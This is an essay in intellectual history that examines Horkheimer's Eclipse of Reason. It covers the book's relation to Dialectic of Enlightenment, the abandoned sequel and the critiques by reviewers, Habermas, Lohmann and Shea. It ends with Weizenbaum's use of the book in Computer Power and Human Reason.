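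The contrast between subjective and objective reason organizes *Eclipse of Reason* but plays no comparable part in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. There, the first tellers of myths were already seeking power, whereas the contrast in *Eclipse of Reason* can easily lead a reader to conclude that people once had a better kind of reason and lost it. Horkheimer tried to correct this impression in an unpublished letter meant for the *Philosophical Review*. He denied that he had ever advocated a return to an "even more mythological" objective reason and wrote that he had attacked enlightenment "in the spirit of enlightenment".

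Commentators disagree about how much these differences matter. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998), an essay defending *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, calls *Eclipse of Reason* "in a sense the popularized version" of that book and cites the historian Rolf Wiggershaus. One could instead read *Eclipse of Reason* as a separate argument, and two older models of criticism help show what would distinguish it. Nietzsche criticized moral ideas by tracing them to the drives and power struggles that produced them. Kant used reason to examine what reason can and cannot do.

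In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno mostly follow Nietzsche, for instance when they trace the general concepts of logic to rulers' power over their subjects. Horkheimer is closer to Kant in *Eclipse of Reason* when he proposes that the two concepts of reason should correct each other. On this view, the label "popularized version" fits the third and fourth chapters of *Eclipse of Reason* well and the first two poorly. The last chapter contains both kinds of argument, since it proposes this mutual critique and also gives an account of reason's origins that is as Nietzschean as anything in the joint book.

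### The disease of reason

In Eclipse of Reason, Horkheimer writes that reason has been diseased from the start because it "was born from man's urge to dominate nature". He traces the "collective madness" of modern times back to the first man who calculatingly viewed the world as prey. Recovery, he says, depends on understanding this original disease, not on curing "the latest symptoms".

William Leiss, writing in the journal *Fast Capitalism*, comments that if Horkheimer is right about this, there is "certainly no cure" and people may as well carry on as they are. He notes the argument that both books end in a "cul-de-sac" but offers a somewhat different interpretation. The worry is that people would have to find a cure by reasoning, when their reasoning is supposed to be diseased.

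Horkheimer answers that people can use reason to recognize the urge behind it. They have to see that their thinking is part of nature, the work of a creature trying to control its surroundings, and that they have been treating it as something above nature. A man who realizes that he has been arguing only to win can begin to listen without needing a different mind. So reason's bad origin does not rule out a cure, but it also does not prove that reason is diseased. Astronomy grew partly out of attempts to predict the fate of kings, and this does not count against astronomy now.

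The claim about the origin is also historically doubtful. Horkheimer gives no evidence about the first human beings, and early hunters had to reason about sharing food, teaching children and settling quarrels as well as catching prey.

*Redeeming Reason* instead denies that the urge to dominate is natural. On this reading, social domination corrupts reason, and people can end it. The essay distinguishes domination over other people, over oneself and over outer nature, and argues that people cannot overcome any of the three without overcoming them all. It quotes Horkheimer's statement that man's eagerness to extend his power comes from "the structure of society" and not directly from his own nature. It also cites the claim in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* that people learned to think abstractly, at a distance from things, because masters had slaves to handle the things for them. The 1944 wording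 of that book also supports this reading. The *Fragments* said that working conditions in "class society" force people to conform, and the published book changed the phrase to "society".

These passages are good evidence that Horkheimer and Adorno did not think human nature doomed anyone. But the Institute for Social Ecology's essay takes the phrase "disease of reason" from the passage in which Horkheimer blames an urge to dominate nature, and he never reconciles that passage with the earlier one about society. He could have said that all human beings have such an urge but only certain societies make it boundless. People could then limit the urge by changing their society, though they could not eliminate it. Leiss himself, in an earlier text that the essay quotes, held that the critique of instrumental reason depends on the possibility of a different relationship with nature that builds on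 the achievements of modern society. As the essay concedes, Horkheimer and Adorno say very little about how people might achieve this relationship.

### The sequel they did not write

Horkheimer and Adorno planned a sequel to *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. The book's preface promises only to prepare "a positive concept of enlightenment", which the sequel was to supply. Crane's translation of their discussions about the sequel covers four meetings between 3 and 14 October 1946, which Adorno's wife Gretel probably recorded.

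On 7 October Horkheimer proposed to start from politics, in particular the coming conflict between Russia and the democracies, then move to a critique of the economy and finally to philosophy. He thought the political and philosophical problems had the same form. People who refused to criticize the democracies because Russia was a tyranny would end up helping Fascism, and people who softened their criticism of Russia because of its promise of progress would be no less totalitarian. He said "We are the Stoics because there is no party," since a critic had to oppose both sides without having a party of his own.

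Three days later Adorno objected that this route would lead only to analogies between politics and logic. He wanted to begin with categories such as concept, judgement and subject, and analyse each one until its social content appeared. He compared the categories to a text, and terms such as "division of labour" to a translation of it. Horkheimer replied that they would have to work through Plato, Aristotle, Mill, Husserl and others again, and that he still did not see what they were aiming for.

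At the last meeting Horkheimer suggested that reason is still healthy where people make judgements without reflecting on them. "No, reason is its own illness," Adorno answered. He meant that people make things worse with the same reasoning they use to make them better, and that they could recover only through the illness itself. Horkheimer pointed out that Hegel could rely on absolute truth, and asked what their own guiding principle was. When Adorno proposed the illness of reason, Horkheimer said they would then be writing *Dialectic of Enlightenment* again. He preferred a more substantial question, such as how far people should take part in self-preservation in a mass society and at what point it becomes madness.

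Horkheimer had earlier considered another guiding principle. In September 1941 he wrote to Adorno that to speak to someone is to recognize that person as a possible member of "the future association of free human beings". He argued that even a concentration camp guard contradicts himself whenever he speaks, unless he condemns his own duties. According to *Language, Mythology, and Enlightenment*, neither man developed the idea in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*.

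Wiggershaus concluded from the discussions that Horkheimer and Adorno were "largely at a loss". Gunzelin Schmid Noerr, who edited Horkheimer's works, thinks their disagreement was one of many reasons the sequel never appeared. Crane objects that the deadlock did not make the sequel impossible, because by 1947 the two men had turned the problem into a new starting point. The records partly support Crane. They disagreed more about where to begin than about what they hoped to show, and Horkheimer suggested starting with thinking, going on to politics and then returning to thinking. But scholars have found none of the chapters the two men said they had completed.

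### Adorno's *Negative Dialectics*

Adorno continued the critique alone in *Negative Dialectics* (1966). He begins with philosophical concepts, as he had wanted to do in 1946. He argues that people think by classifying, and that when they have put an object under a concept, they tend to disregard whatever the concept leaves out, which he calls the nonidentical. When someone judges that a man is free, for example, the word "free" does not cover many of the man's other qualities. The idea of freedom also includes more than this man has, so one can use the judgement to criticize the conditions in which he lives. In 1946 Horkheimer had asked how one could overcome "the abstractness of the concept by means of the concept itself", and Adorno now made this the task of philosophy.

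He also kept the older story about domination. He writes that the control of nature unites human history and leads to the control of people and finally of their inner nature. He sees a line of progress from the slingshot to the megaton bomb, but none from savagery to humanity. Yet the Institute for Social Ecology's essay quotes a passage in which he places the trouble less in people themselves than in conditions that "can and must be changed by human action". In 1968 he still spoke of a condition without domination as a real possibility. The essay adds that Horkheimer gave up that hope in later life.

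## Objections to the critique and later uses of it, 1947–2026

### The first reviewers

Horkheimer and Adorno wanted their sequel to *Dialectic of Enlightenment* to explain what a better kind of reason would be. Reviewers of *Eclipse of Reason* noticed at once that the book lacked this explanation. They wondered how, if people can now use reason only to find means, Horkheimer could have a standard for condemning the result.

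Arthur E. Murphy asked this most sympathetically, in the *Philosophical Review*. Murphy was a leading American philosopher who broadly agreed with the pragmatists but thought their fear of metaphysics had weakened their theory of truth. According to Schmidt, Horkheimer discovered Murphy's work only after his own book was published, and sent him a copy in May 1947. Murphy replied that he had already reviewed it, and he enclosed the review, which the journal printed in March 1948. He called the book "a remarkably penetrating study" and was glad that Horkheimer had not sought a cure in the irrational. But he could not see where people would find "a rational basis for the objective evaluation of social ends". He quoted a difficult sentence about philosophy confronting the world with its principles, and wished he knew what it meant, because he thought it meant "something important".

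In a July 1947 article, Murphy complained that philosophical ideas, once reasons that people offered to a community, had become weapons in a struggle for power. His own answer was that a liberal society should defend its main ideas openly, by appealing to the common sense and purposes of people who have to live together. Horkheimer never took this up, although Murphy's review ended by hoping for a constructive sequel.

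Glenn Negley of Duke University was much harsher in *Ethics* in October 1947. He proposed to examine how reason is used by "the person who proclaims the absence of reason in others", and he resented being told that he could not listen to Beethoven. Against Horkheimer's claim that formal reason can serve "the most diabolical social forces", he cited a magazine article from that August. The article quoted a report on science in Nazi Germany, which had found that no study based on unethical methods was of even routine interest. This was a poor choice of evidence, since judges at Nuremberg convicted sixteen people in the trial of Nazi doctors later that August. Even if the report was right, it showed only that cruel experiments had produced little useful science, and Horkheimer had never said that they produced much.

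Negley had a better point about standards. He agreed with Horkheimer that philosophers should criticize one another's systems, but insisted that they could do so only from facts established by "reasonable methods of inquiry". Schmidt points out that Negley did not say what those methods were. Negley thus left out the same explanation that he and Murphy wanted from Horkheimer. J. B. Mabbott, reviewing the book in the British journal *Philosophy*, found the argument "impressive and convincing" but thought the alternative sketchy. Everett, as described earlier, took it for an ordinary compromise between rationalism and empiricism.

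The book soon fell into obscurity. In July 1952 the New York department store Gimbels advertised "49 TONS of books", including *Eclipse of Reason*, originally $2.75, for fifty-nine cents, or two books for a dollar. Gimbels described it as "Decline of traditional values in modern life", repeating the misunderstanding Horkheimer had feared the jacket would cause.

### The German title

S. Fischer published a German translation by the Frankfurt philosopher Alfred Schmidt in 1967, although some references give 1968. The volume also included Horkheimer's later lectures and notes, and was titled *Zur Kritik der instrumentellen Vernunft* ("On the Critique of Instrumental Reason"). Horkheimer usually writes "subjective reason" in the English text, so the name "critique of instrumental reason" comes largely from the German title. That title also recalls Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, and so suggests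 an examination of what one kind of reason can and cannot do, rather than the darkening suggested by "Eclipse".

The English book *Critique of Instrumental Reason* (1974) contains postwar lectures and essays, such as "Threats to Freedom" and "The Future of Marriage", but not *Eclipse of Reason*.

### Habermas and the charge of self-contradiction

Habermas turned the reviewers' question into a charge of inconsistency. He directed it mainly at *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, where he found a "boundless skepticism toward reason", in a phrase that the Institute for Social Ecology quotes in order to dispute it. Henry Pickford, writing in the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory's *Dialectic of Enlightenment at 80* (2025), reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

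1. People who assert something are using reason to say what is true.
2. Horkheimer and Adorno assert that people always use reason to gain power and never to reach the truth.
3. In asserting this, they therefore do what they say nobody does.

Habermas calls this a performative contradiction. A person who says "I am mute" commits one, because the act of speaking refutes the statement.

The argument depends on the second premise, and Pickford notes that it works only if aiming at power excludes aiming at truth, which it often does not. A prosecutor may badly want to win and still prove that the defendant is guilty. Horkheimer also never accepted so sweeping a claim. He ends *Eclipse of Reason* by saying that the greatest service reason can render is to denounce "what is currently called reason", which assumes that people can still reason in another way. In his lecture *Reason Against Itself*,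 he says that reason can recover only if it can explain how it became a mere instrument. Anyone who explains this correctly has already used reason for more than self-preservation.

Habermas's charge therefore fails against *Eclipse of Reason* as a whole, though Horkheimer invites it. He writes, for example, that reason "has liquidated itself as an agency of ethical, moral, and religious insight". If that were literally true, his own ethical insights could not come from reason.

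Other defenders say that Habermas misunderstands what sort of book *Dialectic of Enlightenment* is. Axel Honneth, a later director of the Institute, reads it as disclosive criticism, in which Horkheimer and Adorno use stories and exaggeration to make familiar institutions look strange, so that readers notice what is wrong with them. Freyenhagen (2024), in *Why Professor Habermas would fail a class on "Dialectic of Enlightenment"*, treats the book as an exercise in self-therapy, meant to unsettle people who think of modern life as the height of moral progress. In *Enlightening* (2026), Freyenhagen again looks less at the book's supposed theses than at the stance Horkheimer and Adorno take as writers. These readings do much less to defend *Eclipse of Reason*, because Horkheimer wrote it with definitions and arguments for a general audience, and a reader can fairly ask whether the arguments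 are sound.

Honneth also admits that his reading leaves open what kind of truth such a book can claim. Pickford tries to answer that question with Aristotle's distinction between actions that are over once they reach their goal, such as walking to a town or losing weight, and activities that are complete at every moment, such as seeing, understanding or living well. A person who eats sensibly to be healthy does not finish being healthy on a certain date, because eating sensibly is part of being healthy.

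Pickford thinks Habermas treats reason as a "logical calculator" that accepts or rejects one statement after another. On that view, reason could examine itself only by judging more statements, using the faculty that is under suspicion. Pickford suggests that self-reflection is instead an activity like living well, and that it aims to change how readers think from day to day rather than give them another belief.

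Pickford presents this as a sketch, and it does not answer the question of standards. He connects such activities with what Weber called value-rational action, in which people devote themselves to something for its own sake. But a fanatic can devote himself to his nation for its own sake, and he may be very reflective about it. Self-reflection explains how Horkheimer can criticize reason without contradicting himself, but people also need some way to tell good ends from bad ones.

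Habermas's remedy is communicative reason, which people use when they talk in order to reach an understanding. He thinks Horkheimer and Adorno overlooked it and knew only the kind of reason that one person uses to control objects. Speakers imply that what they say is true, that it respects norms they share with their listeners, and that they mean it. Listeners can challenge any of these claims and ask for reasons. Habermas finds his standards in these everyday expectations. A government that jails its critics, for instance, prevents the exchange of reasons on which its claim to be legitimate depends. Schmidt notes that Murphy had already come close to this idea, and Horkheimer had tried a similar one in his 1941 letter to Adorno.

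Horkheimer would probably have called communicative reason formal, because it gives people a way to settle on their ends but doesn't determine which ends to choose. The contented workers discussed earlier might freely agree that their jobs are good enough. Habermas can reply that they have not freely agreed if their upbringing and fear of unemployment kept them from imagining anything else. But applying that test requires finding out how they came to want so little, which is the kind of inquiry Horkheimer asked for. Habermas better explains how people can justify criticizing society, but he still needs Horkheimer's suspicion of the agreements people actually reach.

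### Lohmann's dilemma

Georg Lohmann asked about the standard itself, in an essay of 1993 that discusses only *Eclipse of Reason*. His argument, as Shea reports it, runs as follows:

1. To show that instrumental reason is bad, and not just disliked, Horkheimer needs a wider concept of reason.
2. If he has one, it must be metaphysical, and his own history says that metaphysics is finished.
3. If he does not have one, his criticism is groundless.

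Lohmann sympathizes with the book and accepts as damaging Horkheimer's argument that people who live only for self-preservation end up destroying the self they wanted to preserve. But he thinks the argument shows "only that these approaches do not work".

That is a larger concession than Lohmann suggests. If people care only about preserving themselves, and their way of doing so leaves no self to preserve, they are failing by their own standard. Even someone who believes that reason can only find means has to admit this. But Horkheimer weakens this argument by exaggerating how far the self has disappeared.

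The best-known reply is that Horkheimer is practising immanent critique. Marshall (1999), in *Towards an Understanding of Max Horkheimer*, develops this reply against Habermas, using the passage in the last chapter of *Eclipse of Reason* where Horkheimer asks philosophers to measure society against its own ideals. Marshall also quotes the sentence that puzzled Murphy. His quotation, in which philosophers are to criticize "the relation between the two", is much clearer than Schmidt's, in which they are to criticize "the two", meaning principles and reality.

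This reply shows that Lohmann's choice leaves out an option, which is to take the critic's standards from the society itself. But the reply doesn't work against people who reject that society's ideals, as the Nazis openly did. To condemn the Nazis, Horkheimer has to explain why justice and equality deserve more respect than a racial ideal. In the same passage he calls the great ideals "nature's protestations against her plight", which suggests that he values them because they express suffering.

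Suffering had been Horkheimer's starting point since the 1930s. In 1933 he wrote that people's striving for happiness is "a natural fact requiring no justification", and in another essay that year he denied that morality can have any foundation. Shea uses these essays to answer Lohmann. The principles of Horkheimer's early work were provisional, and he thought claims could be true without being final. Shea's example is a diagnosis of cancer. Doctors may one day give up the concept of cancer, but for now a patient either has the disease or does not.

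The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same starting point in a note Horkheimer wrote in the late 1960s, near the end of his career. In it he gives up any positive account of the good, but allows that one might define it as "the attempt to abolish evil". The Encyclopedia also raises doubts about the appeal to suffering in *Eclipse of Reason*. Horkheimer says there that philosophers should put what the victims of oppression have done into "language that will be heard", but he does not explain how this would create solidarity, and he may rely too much on compassion.

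Even so, the appeal to suffering is a good answer to Lohmann. Every justification has to stop somewhere, and people do not choose to mind pain. The appeal does not refute someone who minds only their own pain, but Lohmann's demand for a comprehensive concept of reason would not persuade that person either.

Horkheimer's defenders rarely mention that this answer requires him to withdraw much of his criticism of Russell. If Horkheimer may start from the fact that people want to escape suffering, and offer no further justification, Russell may start from his horror at cruelty. Horkheimer can still criticize society this way, but he has to give up the claim that ideals lose all rational support once people stop believing in objective reason.

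### Shea's objection

Shea defends the Horkheimer of the 1930s but thinks that he gave up the modest position he held then in *Eclipse of Reason*. There Horkheimer attributes modern barbarism to the mistaken belief in an abstract ego that stands apart from nature and rules it. He calls this separation false because nature and spirit are "inextricably interconnected", and he traces the impulse behind it through myth, metaphysics and science. Shea argues that Horkheimer thus bases his criticism on a claim about how things are at all times, which fits Horkheimer's own 1933 definition of metaphysics.

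On Shea's reading, Horkheimer does not simply contradict himself. He identified metaphysics with the belief that concepts can match their objects perfectly, so he assumed he had avoided it by insisting that something, which Adorno later called the nonidentical, always escapes the concept. Shea calls the result a "metaphysics of nonidentity". It is dogmatic in its own way, because it rejects every claim to have grasped an object completely and can only tear such claims down.

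Shea overstates this part of his case. The passages he quotes from *Eclipse of Reason* do not use the term "nonidentity". Horkheimer also defines truth there as "the adequation of name and thing", so he still wants words to fit what they describe. The idea that something escapes our concepts also predates 1947. Horkheimer wrote of an "irreducible tension between concept and being" in a 1933 essay that Shea admires. If he could hold this view provisionally then, he could do so later. A botanist who has seen exceptions to every classification of a plant family can expect exceptions to the next one without claiming to know the eternal structure of reality.

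Shea is right, however, about Horkheimer's statement that reason was diseased from the start. Horkheimer presents this as true of reason in every age and does not say what evidence could count against it. However the dispute over that passage is resolved, Horkheimer could drop the statement and still argue that people in industrial societies have stopped examining their ends.

### Weizenbaum on computers

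The best-known use of *Eclipse of Reason* in writing about computers is by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had left Nazi Germany as a boy. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. The last chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) is titled "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason".

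In that chapter Weizenbaum quotes Horkheimer's passage about justice, equality, happiness and tolerance losing their intellectual roots. He takes from it the idea that people had reduced reason to calculation before they had computers, which then strengthened the habit. This is faithful to Horkheimer, who had compared reason to an adding machine in *The End of Reason*. Weizenbaum concludes that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, such as deciding court cases, even if computers can perform them.

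Horkheimer would have drawn the line somewhat differently. The judge in his traffic court is human, and keeping computers out of the court would not make that judge examine the purpose of the law. Weizenbaum knew that people could think mechanically without machines, but he trusted individual judgement more than Horkheimer did, and he appealed to scientists and teachers to use their own. He said little about the economic pressures that Horkheimer thought had weakened people's judgement.

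Weizenbaum also needed a standard. He thought some projects, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, should disgust any civilized person. He objected to automatic speech recognition because he feared that governments would use it to listen in on telephone calls. The first argument works only for readers who share his disgust. The second appeals to consequences, much as Dewey did in testing ends, and people can check it against what governments do. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, objected in a review that moralizing that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by those in authority.
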